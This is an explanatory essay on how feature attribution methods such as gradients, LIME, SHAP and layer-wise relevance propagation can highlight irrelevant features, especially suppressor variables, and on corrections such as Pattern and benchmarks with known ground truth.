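# Misleading explanations of AI models: how irrelevant features come to be highlighted, and when explanations can be trusted

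## What explanation methods measure, and what counts as an irrelevant feature

A machine learning model is a function, fitted to example data, that turns an input such as a photograph, a patient's record or a loan application into an output such as a label or a risk score. Its target is the real-world quantity its makers trained it to predict. Large models have far too many parameters for a person to read off why an input led to a particular output, so researchers in explainable AI have developed dozens of methods meant to explain outputs afterwards. Most are feature attribution methods. A feature is one item of the input, such as a pixel, a word or a blood pressure reading, and a feature attribution gives each feature a score for how much it contributed to the output. For images, researchers usually display the scores as a picture called a saliency map.

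These explanations can mislead by giving a high score to a feature that has no bearing on what the reader wants to know, and the reader can't tell from the picture when this has happened. We can call a feature "irrelevant" only once we have specified what the method computes and what the reader is asking.

### How the main methods assign scores

Take a model with two features, f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ − 2x₂, and the input (2, 1). The output is 4.

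The simplest attribution is the gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes when feature i changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Here it is (3, −2). These sensitivities do not add up to the output. Multiplying each by the feature's value gives gradient times input, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, which is (6, −2) and sums to 4. The two methods can rank features in opposite orders. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a capital forecast, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, with $100,000 in the first investment and $1,000 in the second. The gradient is almost ten times larger for the second investment, which is therefore the better place to put the next dollar. Gradient times input is larger for the first, which contributes $105,000 of the final $115,000.

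Gradients have a blind spot where a function goes flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 from then on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although moving x from 0 to 2 is what raised the output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, needs a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information (often a black image), and averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

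IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

For the flat function, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is therefore ½, and the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the full change in output. In general, the scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs no access to the model's internals. It makes many altered copies of the input by switching off random words or image patches, runs the model f on each copy, and fits a simple linear model g to the results. The fit minimises Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², where z is an altered copy, z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which parts remain, and π(z) gives more weight to copies close to the original. The coefficients of g are the explanation, and LIME limits the number of parts g can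 use to keep it short.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. Features take the place of players:

φᵢ = average over all orderings of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of features that come before i in the ordering, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. An ordinary model needs a value for every feature, so v(S) requires a rule for handling the unknown ones. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defined SHAP by setting v(S) to the expected output given the known values, E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. It also showed that LIME's regression returns exact Shapley values for a particular choice of the weights π.

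*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation, which applies mainly to neural networks. The method passes the output score backwards through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron j divides its share of the score, called its relevance Rⱼ, among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions to its input: Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ, where zᵢⱼ is the activation of neuron i times the weight from i to j. In the basic version, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

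### Where they agree and where they part

With a baseline of zero, all of these methods except the plain gradient give (6, −2) on the example. The gradient is constant, so averaging it along a line, as integrated gradients does, changes nothing. Switching features off turns the model into 6z′₁ − 2z′₂, which LIME's linear fit recovers exactly if no penalty shrinks the coefficients. In the Shapley calculation, x₁ adds 6 and x₂ adds −2 in either order. Relevance propagation splits the output of 4 in the proportions 6/4 and −2/4. More generally, Ancona and colleagues proved that gradient times input, integrated gradients, a common form of relevance propagation and two other methods give the same result whenever the model behaves linearly. SHAP also requires the features to be independent. Under that condition, Lundberg and Lee obtain wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]) for a linear model with weights wᵢ, which is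 the same answer with the average input as the baseline.

The scores can differ when the function is not linear. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each feature one half, because neither raises the minimum without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these two answers somewhat subjective, and it is hard to see what fact about the function could settle it. The choice of baseline matters as much. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the example of the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), for which integrated gradients gives (½, ½) from the baseline (0, 0) and (0, 1) from the baseline (1, 0).

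Dependence between features can change the scores even for a linear model. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ in the running example follow a joint normal distribution with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.5. Given x₁ = 2, the expected value of x₂ is now 1, so v({1}) = 6 − 2 = 4. Given only x₂ = 1, the expected value of x₁ is 0.5, so v({2}) = 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. Averaging over the two orderings gives scores of 4.25 and −0.25. They still sum to 4, but x₂ has lost most of its negative score although the model has not changed.

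Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, call this version of the Shapley value observational. The alternative, the interventional version, fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones, and it returns (6, −2) here. To compare the two on real data, they trained a linear model on the health records of 25,535 people. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index, to predict death within five years. Body mass index still received nonzero observational scores, because it correlates with features the model did use. Its interventional scores were zero. A drawback of the interventional version is that it runs the model on combinations of values that may never occur in reality.

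Several of these methods come with a proof that they are the only one to satisfy some list of reasonable requirements, but the proofs settle less than they seem to. Lundberg and Lee's theorem singles out Shapley values only after v is chosen, and the choice of v accounts for the difference between 4.25 and 6. For integrated gradients, *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. It gives four new sets of requirements that do single out the method within a stated class. Sarpong and Commey conclude that there is "no assumption-free feature-attribution method". They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

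### Two questions that readers run together

Readers who see a highlighted feature tend to conclude both that the model used it and that it is informative about the target. Either conclusion can be true without the other.

A model can use a feature that carries no information about the target. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) describes a model that predicts epilepsy from activity in one brain region and also uses a sensor over an unaffected region, which helps it subtract noise. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. A model can also ignore informative features when several carry the same information. For example, a model fitted to use as few features as possible may keep one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others, though a biologist could have learned something about the disease from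 each of them.

A distractor is a feature that an explanation may highlight although it is irrelevant to the question asked. There are two kinds, because the question may be about the model or about the target. A feature is irrelevant to the model if changing it never changes the output, whatever values the other features take, as with body mass index in the mortality model. A feature is irrelevant to the target if the two are statistically independent, as with the epilepsy model's extra sensor. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) use this second definition to set a requirement called the statistical association property, which is that any feature a method marks as important must be statistically associated with the target. They report that the gradient, integrated gradients, LIME, relevance propagation and both versions of SHAP can all violate it.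 So observational Shapley values, which Chen and colleagues call "true to the data", take account of correlations among the inputs but can still highlight a feature that is statistically independent of the target.

The question of use also applies to a model's internal activity. Researchers try to explain this activity with tools such as sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to represent it with a few active features that people can label.

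### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse the two, and that the worst case is a plausible but unfaithful explanation. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning.

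They therefore argue that neither people's approval of an explanation nor their performance when using it can measure its faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People using it would learn to distrust predictions explained by punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

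Ancona and colleagues found a milder version in a network that reads handwritten digits. For an image of a zero, integrated gradients highlighted the empty middle, which seems a sensible reason to call something a zero. Occlusion, which blanks one pixel at a time and records the change in output, gave a more scattered map. The researchers then deleted pixels in the order each method ranked them. At first, deleting the pixels ranked highest by occlusion had the larger effect on the output, but after about 20 deletions the integrated gradients ranking had the larger effect. Occlusion had captured the effect of single pixels, while integrated gradients had captured the effect of many together.

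Jacovi and Goldberg also think it a mistake to treat faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so a determined critic will always find an input where it fails. They ask instead whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task and range of inputs. That seems right, but even a perfectly faithful explanation would only show which features the model uses. A faithful explanation of the epilepsy model, for example, has to mention the extra sensor.

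### What people want explanations for

People often use explanations to catch shortcuts, where a model relies on a feature that correlates with the target only because of a common cause or an accident of data collection. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME highlighted words such as "Posting", part of the message header, which appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. The classifier's accuracy was only 57.3% on a new collection of websites about religion. Ribeiro and colleagues also trained a classifier on 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the model before they saw explanations and three did afterwards,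 while the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

The model used snow, and snow was associated with the target in the training photographs, so it is not a distractor in either sense defined above. It is a bad feature because the association will not last. The students knew this from general knowledge, and no attribution method computes it. To catch a shortcut, a reader therefore needs a faithful explanation of which features the model used and enough knowledge to judge whether their association with the target will last. An expert has much less to go on when the highlighted feature is an unfamiliar gene or a patch of tissue.

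Checking a model for discrimination also starts with finding out which features it uses. Suppose a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex. Haufe and colleagues point out that the model may be using what sex indicates about job performance in the training data, or it may be removing the influence of sex from another feature, and the score doesn't distinguish the two. A score of zero doesn't rule out discrimination either, because a model that never sees a protected attribute can still depend on it through correlated features. Chen and colleagues suggest observational Shapley values as one way to detect this. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) compares the two versions of Shapley values on four prediction tasks built from US census data.

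In scientific discovery, the model is a tool for finding features that carry information about the target. Chen and colleagues took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, so they knew which genes were relevant. They fitted a model that favours few features and ranked the genes by each kind of Shapley value. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 than the interventional one, and both beat chance. The interventional ranking improved when they instead fitted a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes, so how well a ranking recovers the relevant genes also depends on the choice of model.

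The last purpose is choosing an intervention, and the information needed depends on what the intervention is meant to change. A rejected loan applicant who wants a different decision needs to know which features the model uses. Chen and colleagues let simulated applicants each replace up to ten of their highest-scoring features with average values. The predicted risk of default fell much more when the features were ranked by interventional scores than by observational ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because for their model the interventional score is the amount by which that replacement changes the prediction (in log odds). A lender or doctor usually wants to change the target itself, such as the actual default or illness. For that, it isn't enough to know that the model uses a feature or that the feature is associated with the target. A model can use a symptom that is closely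 associated with a disease, but treating the symptom may leave the disease unchanged. Haufe and colleagues therefore argue that recommending interventions from attribution scores requires knowledge of the causal structure behind the data.

### With and without intent

Most misleading explanations are unintentional. A developer trains an accurate model, and an analyst applies a standard explanation method, which assigns importance to a distractor because of how the data, model and method interact.

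In other cases, someone alters the input to change the explanation. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019), Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues made barely visible changes to images that turned the saliency map into a picture of the attacker's choosing while leaving the model's output almost constant.

Someone can also train a model to produce misleading explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg describe work in which researchers trained models to imitate another model's predictions while producing different explanations. The researchers did this to test a method, but a company that has to justify its decisions could do the same to hide what those decisions depend on. The company may not need to retrain anything. Haufe and colleagues note that because standard methods disagree with one another, a provider can pick whichever explanation suits it.

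## Why an accurate model gives weight to features that carry no information

An explanation can highlight an uninformative feature even when nobody has tampered with the input or the model, the model makes the best predictions the data allow, and the explanation method describes the model correctly. The cause is a suppressor variable, a feature that has no statistical association with the target but helps the model cancel noise in another feature, as the extra sensor did in the epilepsy example.

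*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) discusses the problem for brain imaging, where researchers often read the weights of a linear model as a map of the brain areas involved in a task. A surgeon deciding where to remove tissue needs to know where a brain function originates, but an accurate model can have large weights at places that have nothing to do with that function.

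### How an uninformative feature improves a prediction

The simplest case has two features:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Suppose x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s is the signal, which is also the target, and d is a disturbance independent of s. Someone who sees only x₂ can do no better than guess s, and someone who sees only x₁ gets a noisy version of it. A linear model with the weights (1, −1) computes x₁ − x₂ = s + d − d = s and makes no errors. The best model therefore gives the uninformative feature as much weight as the informative one.

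Real noise rarely cancels so neatly. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse a version in which x₂ removes only part of it. The target y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the features are

x₁ = y + n₁

x₂ = n₂

The noise terms follow a joint normal distribution with mean 0, standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and correlation c. To find the best linear model, start with the best estimate of n₁ from x₂, which by the standard regression formula is (cσ₁/σ₂)x₂. Subtracting this from x₁ leaves y plus some remaining noise with variance σ₁²(1 − c²). The remaining noise is independent of x₂, so x₂ has nothing more to contribute. The best rule is to predict +1 whenever

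x₁ − (cσ₁/σ₂)x₂ > 0

which means that w₂/w₁ = −cσ₁/σ₂. Wilming and colleagues get the same ratio from the general formula for two normally distributed classes with a common covariance matrix Σ. In that formula the weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), and the class means here are μ₊ = (1, 0) and μ₋ = (−1, 0).

If σ₁² = 0.8, σ₂² = 0.5 and c = 0.8, the ratio is −1.01. Scaled so that their squares sum to 1, the weights are about 0.70 and −0.71, so the uninformative feature gets slightly more weight. Using both features reduces the noise variance from 0.8 to 0.29. Accuracy is Φ(1/noise standard deviation), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It is 50% with x₂ alone, about 87% with x₁ alone and about 97% with both features.

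A single input shows where the gain comes from. If we know only that x₁ = 0.5, the probability that y = +1 is 78%. If we then learn that x₂ = 0, it rises to 97%. If we learn instead that x₂ = 1, it falls to 3%, because n₁ is then probably close to 1 as well, and an x₁ of only 0.5 points to y = −1. So x₂ becomes informative once we know x₁. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of association. A feature has an unconditional association with the target if knowing it alone improves the prediction, and a conditional association if it improves the prediction once other features are known. A suppressor such as x₂ has only a conditional association with the target.

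The imbalance can be larger. With c = −0.8, σ₁² = 1 and σ₂² = 0.15, the informative feature gets a weight of 0.44 and the suppressor gets 0.90, so an analyst who kept only the top-ranked feature would keep the wrong one. This is partly because the weights depend on the features' units. If the analyst first rescales both features to the same variance, the suppressor's weight in this model is always smaller than the informative feature's, though in both numerical examples it is still more than half as large.

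In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe and colleagues consider a hypothetical disease that is related to blood pressure but equally common at all ages. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model can diagnose the disease better if it compares each patient's reading with what is normal at that age. The model therefore gives age a weight, and a doctor who sees this in the explanation may conclude that age affects the risk.

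Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, simulate a case where the error could be mistaken for medical advice. Patients take a blood glucose test for diabetes after ignoring an instruction to skip breakfast. Their glucose is 85 + 0.4C + 40Y plus noise, where C is their carbohydrate intake at breakfast and Y is 1 for the 15% of patients who have diabetes. With a glucose reading of 130, the probability of diabetes is about 87% if C was 40 but about 1% if C was 80, because a big breakfast is enough to explain the high reading. Observational Shapley values therefore give a large breakfast a negative score, which a naive reader could take to mean that carbohydrates protect against diabetes. The glucose reading is a collider, a variable with two or more causes. Once we know its value, evidence for one cause counts against the other, even if the causes are unrelated.

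Haufe and colleagues believe that suppressors are widespread in real data, and suggest that lighting and weather could be suppressors in photographs. The derivations establish that the effect can be large, but not how often it is large.

### The statistical association property and the methods that violate it

In symbols, the statistical association property for a feature xⱼ with score eⱼ is

eⱼ indicates importance ⇒ xⱼ and y are statistically dependent

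A method can have this property and still miss half of the associated features, so the property is a minimum requirement and doesn't guarantee a good explanation.

One counterexample is enough to show that a method lacks this property, and the two-feature problem provides one. Wilming and colleagues insert the best classifier, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, into the formula that defines each method and check whether the score of x₂ is zero. The numbers below are for the input (0.5, 1), where f = −0.36, with a baseline of zero, which is also the mean of both features.

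| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, LIME (up to a common factor) | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, basic relevance propagation, interventional SHAP | 0.35 | −0.71 |
| Observational SHAP | 0.01 | −0.37 |
| Counterfactual explanation (change in each feature) | +0.25 | −0.26 |

The gradient of a linear function is its weights. Wilming and colleagues assume that LIME draws its altered copies from a normal distribution instead of switching features off, in which case its scores are approximately proportional to the weights. The methods in the second row multiply each weight by the feature's value. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the input that would change the decision. This change follows the shortest path to the boundary between the classes, which runs in the direction of the weights, so it changes x₂ slightly more than x₁.

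Observational SHAP takes the correlation between the features into account, yet it still gives x₂ a nonzero score. When x₂ comes first in the ordering, it gets no credit, since the expected output given x₂ alone is always zero. When x₂ comes second, it gets the difference between the full output and the expected output given x₁, which is −0.36 − 0.38 = −0.74. The average is −0.37, and x₁ gets almost nothing. Using the correlations is therefore not enough to ensure that x₂ gets a score of zero, although some methods that use them differently, such as Pattern, do give it that score.

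The list of violations also includes Deep Taylor decomposition (a generalisation of relevance propagation), partial dependence plots (which show the average output as a function of one feature), and permutation importance (which measures how much shuffling one feature's values increases the error). These results concern one small linear problem, but without some special reason, we shouldn't expect a method that fails on the simplest possible case to succeed on harder ones. Haufe and colleagues point out that the problem also affects linear models that people call interpretable and read without any explanation method.

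An explanation that satisfies the property can still mislead. *Role of Suppressor Variables in Primary Prevention Obesity Research* describes negative suppression, in which a feature's regression weight has the opposite sign from its correlation with the outcome. This happens in the two-feature problem if we add a little of the signal to the suppressor, so that x₂ = 0.2y + n₂. High values of x₂ are now more common in class +1, but the best model gives x₂ a negative weight, 0.87 times the size of the weight on x₁, because x₂ is still mainly useful for cancelling noise.

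Martin and Haufe found the same reversal in a simulation where a model predicted diabetes from body mass index and two blood sugar measurements. Body mass index was positively associated with diabetes, but its observational Shapley values were negative overall. This explanation satisfies the property because body mass index is associated with diabetes.

### Why removal tests do not catch the problem

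Researchers commonly test the faithfulness of an explanation by removing the features it ranks highest and measuring how much worse the model performs. In image classification, this procedure is called pixel flipping. The reasoning is that removing an irrelevant feature would not hurt the model's performance.

A suppressor passes this test. In the worked example, setting the weight of x₂ to zero lowers accuracy from 97% to 87%. Shuffling the values of x₂ among the inputs lowers it to 81%, which is worse than for a model trained without x₂, because the model now subtracts the noise from a different input. A method that highlights x₂ therefore counts as faithful, while one that gives it a score of zero appears to have missed something. Haufe and colleagues conclude that the methods and the tests share a limitation, since neither takes into account how the data were generated.

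Retraining the model after each removal doesn't help either, because the best model without x₂ is also 87% accurate. Ewald and colleagues prove that a rise in error after retraining means the removed feature is associated with the target conditional on all the others, provided that the full and the reduced model are both the best possible for their features, measured by squared error or by cross-entropy (a standard error measure for predicted probabilities). A suppressor does have this conditional association, so the test is right to detect it. Testing for unconditional association requires training a model on the single feature and comparing it with a constant guess. A model trained on x₂ alone does no better than the constant guess.

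Shuffling can even make features appear relevant when they have neither kind of association. Ewald and colleagues simulated 10,000 cases with five features, of which X₁ and its near copy X₂ had nothing to do with the target. A linear model with interaction terms explained 99.7% of the variance on test data, but it included 0.36X₁ − 0.36X₂. On real inputs these terms cancel. Shuffling either feature alone breaks the match between them, so the error rises and both appear relevant. Retraining without them correctly showed that neither was needed.

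### Is the explanation wrong if the model does use the feature?

The main objection is that the scores are correct. The model has a weight of −0.71 on x₂, so an explanation that left x₂ out would misreport the model. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) set out this view in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They treat an algorithm's inputs as causes of its output, and they distinguish the true property of an object from the number entered into the algorithm. Attribution then concerns how the output changes when we change one input and hold the others fixed. They say that this describes a technical system, not causal relations in the world outside the computer. Chen and colleagues also think that most applications call for explanations that are true to the model.

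This seems right as an account of what interventional scores mean. Haufe and colleagues agree that most attribution methods aim to identify the features a model uses, but they reply that people want explanations for purposes that require more than that.

They also question whether "the model uses x₂" is as clear as it sounds. In the first example, editing x₂ in a data file while leaving x₁ alone changes the output. But if the disturbance itself grows stronger, x₁ and x₂ rise together and x₁ − x₂ stays the same. The output is statistically independent of the feature the model supposedly relies on. Similarly, a model that corrects blood pressure for age may produce diagnoses that depend less on age than those of a model that isn't given age.

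Checking a model against expert knowledge is one purpose that needs more. In the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues imagine a doctor who learns that sneezing and headache counted towards a model's diagnosis of flu and uses this to decide whether to trust the model. The doctor is judging whether the highlighted symptoms are signs of flu. If one of the highlighted features were a suppressor, the doctor might reject an excellent model because the feature has no known link to the disease, or might trust the explanation and come to believe in a link that doesn't exist. Wilming and colleagues worry that a pathologist might look for familiar patterns in a saliency map and ignore the rest, so that the map and the pathologist's prior beliefs reinforce each other.

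Attribution scores are also hard to interpret when a developer is looking for shortcuts. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature salience* that a watermark can get a high score just because it helps the model remove noise. Unlike a model that relies on a shortcut, a model that uses a suppressor may do just as well on data without it. In the first example, when there is no disturbance, d = 0 and x₁ − x₂ still equals s. A developer can't tell from an attribution score whether the model relies on a shortcut, which calls for repair, or uses a suppressor, which may not.

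Scientific discovery is a harder case because the statistical association property may be too strict for it. Haufe and colleagues describe the hope that explanations will reveal diseases caused by complex interactions between unknown genetic factors. Ewald and colleagues give an example of an interaction. Two fair coins are tossed independently, and the target is 1 if exactly one lands heads. Neither coin alone is associated with the target, but together they determine it. A method that satisfies the property cannot highlight either coin, yet a scientist would want to find both.

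For this reason, Martin and Haufe accept that looking at features one at a time is not enough. But each coin resembles a suppressor, since both are associated with the target only conditionally on another variable. In the coin example the features cause the target, while in the breakfast example the target and the suppressor both cause a third variable. Martin and Haufe argue that telling such cases apart requires causal knowledge, which observational data alone generally can't provide. That weakens the claim that the property is necessary for discovery, but it doesn't justify the standard methods, whose scores don't distinguish a suppressor from a true interaction.

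An explanation that highlights x₂ is still useful for several purposes. A developer who wants to drop unused inputs needs to know what the model uses, and dropping x₂ would reduce accuracy by ten percentage points. Whoever maintains the sensor that measures x₂ has the same reason to keep it working. Ewald and colleagues mention a doctor who wants to know whether the best possible prediction requires measuring a particular biomarker, or whether other biomarkers can replace it. This is a question about conditional association, and a suppressor may well be worth measuring. The explanation is also useful to the rejected loan applicant, provided that the applicant can change one input without changing the others.

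### Accurate models that work differently from the world

Even with suppressors set aside, a faithful explanation of an accurate model may not describe the phenomenon the model predicts. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this is true however good the model and the explanation become. We establish accuracy by comparing the model's predictions with outcomes, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither comparison involves the structure of the phenomenon, by which Oh and Jin mean its causal or mechanistic organisation.

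In 2021, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Saliency maps highlighted, among other things, the markers that distinguish left from right on the image. Swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size, so the networks did rely on the markers. The markers were predictive because the positive and negative images came from different sources. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The maps were faithful to the networks, but they highlighted the markers in the same way as cloudy areas of the lung, so telling the two apart required knowledge of radiology and of where the images came from.

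Testing at other hospitals exposed that error, but it could not expose reliance on a feature that accompanies the disease in every population anyone can test. Oh and Jin suggest that the way patients are positioned for the X-ray may be one such feature. If so, a model that relied on positioning would make the same predictions on all the available data as a model that relied on signs of disease. A sick patient positioned like a healthy one would reveal the difference, but if no such patient turns up, someone who already suspects that positioning matters has to create the case deliberately. A saliency map that highlighted positioning would even satisfy the statistical association property.

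Even a model that agrees with the phenomenon on every possible input may work differently from it, because many mechanisms can compute the same function. For example, a program can find the larger of two numbers a and b by comparing them, or by calculating (a + b + |a − b|)/2. If the process in nature is a comparison, a faithful explanation of the second program's steps would misdescribe nature. Both programs predict perfectly and both can be explained faithfully, so a scientist can't tell from these two facts alone whether the model is what Oh and Jin call structure-matching or structure-diverging. This problem mainly affects explanations of a model's internal steps. Shapley values, for instance, depend only on the function, so they would be the same for both programs and can't show which mechanism is at work.

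One possible answer is to train only models built with the correct causal structure, so that a faithful explanation has to describe that structure. Oh and Jin respond that the explanation would then describe a structure the modeller had assumed rather than one discovered through the model. The restriction also fixes only what the modeller specifies. It might force a model to compute the right intermediate quantities without determining how it computes each one.

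This seems correct, but the conclusion is fairly modest. Scientists seldom publish a mechanism based on a saliency map alone, and Oh and Jin take the usual follow-up work as a sign that researchers already recognise the gap. They allow that a faithful explanation can suggest a hypothesis worth testing if it fits existing theory, agrees with evidence from better-understood systems, or permits an experiment. In the X-ray example, researchers could test whether the model still finds the disease in a ward that images every patient in the same position.

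## Correcting explanations for suppressors, and testing the correction

A suppressor can get a large weight because a model's weights describe how to extract the target from the features. Statisticians call this kind of model, which predicts the target from the data, a backward model. To see which features carry the signal, a reader needs a forward model, which describes how the signal produces the data. In the simplest suppressor problem, the forward model is x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, and the backward model is s = x₁ − x₂. The signal has the coefficients (1, 0) in the forward model, while the weights of the backward model are (1, −1).

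Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, point out that the direction of the weights depends largely on the disturbance. If we change the second equation to x₂ = 2d, the best weights become (1, −½), although the signal is still only in x₁. If instead we add some of the signal to x₂, the best weights keep their direction and change only in size or sign, because they still have to cancel d. We therefore can't work out where the signal is from the weights alone, and need the data as well.

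### The Pattern correction

In their 2014 paper on brain imaging, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues showed how to get from a linear backward model to the matching forward model. Let ŝ = wᵀx be the model's output, and write the features as x = aŝ + ε, where ε is the part of the features that is uncorrelated with the output. Taking the covariance of both sides with ŝ gives Cov(x, ŝ) = a · Var(ŝ), so

a = Cov(x, ŝ) / Var(ŝ) = Σw / (wᵀΣw)

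where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. This method, called Pattern, replaces each weight with the covariance between that feature and the model's output, up to a common factor.

In the simplest problem the output is s. The covariance of x₁ with the output is Cov(s + d, s) = Var(s), and the covariance of x₂ with the output is Cov(d, s) = 0. The scores are therefore (1, 0), with zero for the suppressor x₂. Wilming and colleagues also get zero for x₂ in the noisier problem, where x₂ removes only part of the noise. The output there is proportional to x₁ − (cσ₁/σ₂)x₂, whose covariance with x₂ is cσ₁σ₂ − (cσ₁/σ₂)σ₂² = 0.

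The zero for x₂ depends on how well the model is fitted. Suppose that s and d both have variance 1 and that a penalty on large weights shrinks the weights to (1, −0.5). The output is then s + 0.5d, and its covariances are 1.5 with x₁ and 0.5 with x₂. Pattern now highlights x₂ a little, because the output still contains some of the disturbance.

### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

A deep network has no single weight vector, so Kindermans and colleagues applied the correction to one neuron at a time. For each neuron, they used training images to estimate the direction in which its inputs vary with its output. The neurons they studied mostly output zero when their input is negative. Such a neuron needs to cancel disturbances only for images that activate it, so they estimated a separate pattern, a₊, for those images. PatternNet runs the backward pass that normally computes a gradient, but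 replaces the weights with the patterns. PatternAttribution replaces each weight with the product of that weight and the corresponding entry of a₊.

They tested both on VGG-16, a network that classifies photographs. For each neuron, they subtracted the estimated signal from the inputs and checked how well a linear fit could still predict the neuron's output from the remainder. In the higher layers, using the weights as the signal direction was not much better than using a random direction, while the learned patterns removed much more of the information. This suggests that the weights of real networks largely serve to cancel disturbances, as in the two-feature problem. They also replaced patches of each image with their average colour, starting with the highest-ranked. The network's confidence fell fastest when the patches were ranked by PatternAttribution. However, suppressors pass removal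 tests too, so the result doesn't show that the method leaves them out.

### Images with known answers

To test for that, researchers need data in which they know which features carry the signal. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, made images of 8 × 8 pixels by adding together two patterns and correlated noise. The signal pattern, whose sign depends on the class, has one blob in the upper left and one in the lower left. The distractor pattern, whose strength is unrelated to the class, has blobs in the upper left and upper right. A linear classifier can use the upper right to remove the distractor from the upper left, so the pixels in the upper right are suppressors, and any importance an explanation assigns to them is a false positive.

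The experiment used 100 datasets at each of several signal strengths and measured how well each method separated signal pixels from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIME levelled off at around 0.6. SHAP and relevance propagation did moderately well, and Pattern, PatternNet and PatternAttribution came close to 1 when the signal was strong. Pattern's success is unsurprising because the images follow the linear forward model it assumes. More worryingly, the PatternNet and PatternAttribution maps for a single image looked almost the same as their averages over all images, and barely resembled the image they were supposed to explain.

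One possible reason comes from *When Explanations Lie* (2019), which analyses methods that modify the backward pass. A backward pass multiplies together one matrix per layer, and for PatternNet the product tends towards a matrix of rank 1. Such a matrix turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector, so the map hardly depends on which output the user wants explained. The available theorems did not establish this convergence for PatternAttribution.

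Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the tests to non-linear problems. Their 64 × 64 images contain tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from the game Tetris, on a noisy background. There are four tasks:

- **LIN:** the image has a T shape in the upper left or an L shape in the lower right, added to the background.
- **MULT:** the same shapes multiply the background instead.
- **RIGID:** the T or L can appear anywhere, in any of four rotations.
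- **XOR:** both shapes appear in every image, each either lighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match.

The background is white noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. White noise is independent from pixel to pixel. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a pixel just outside a shape carries information about the noise inside the shape and becomes a suppressor.

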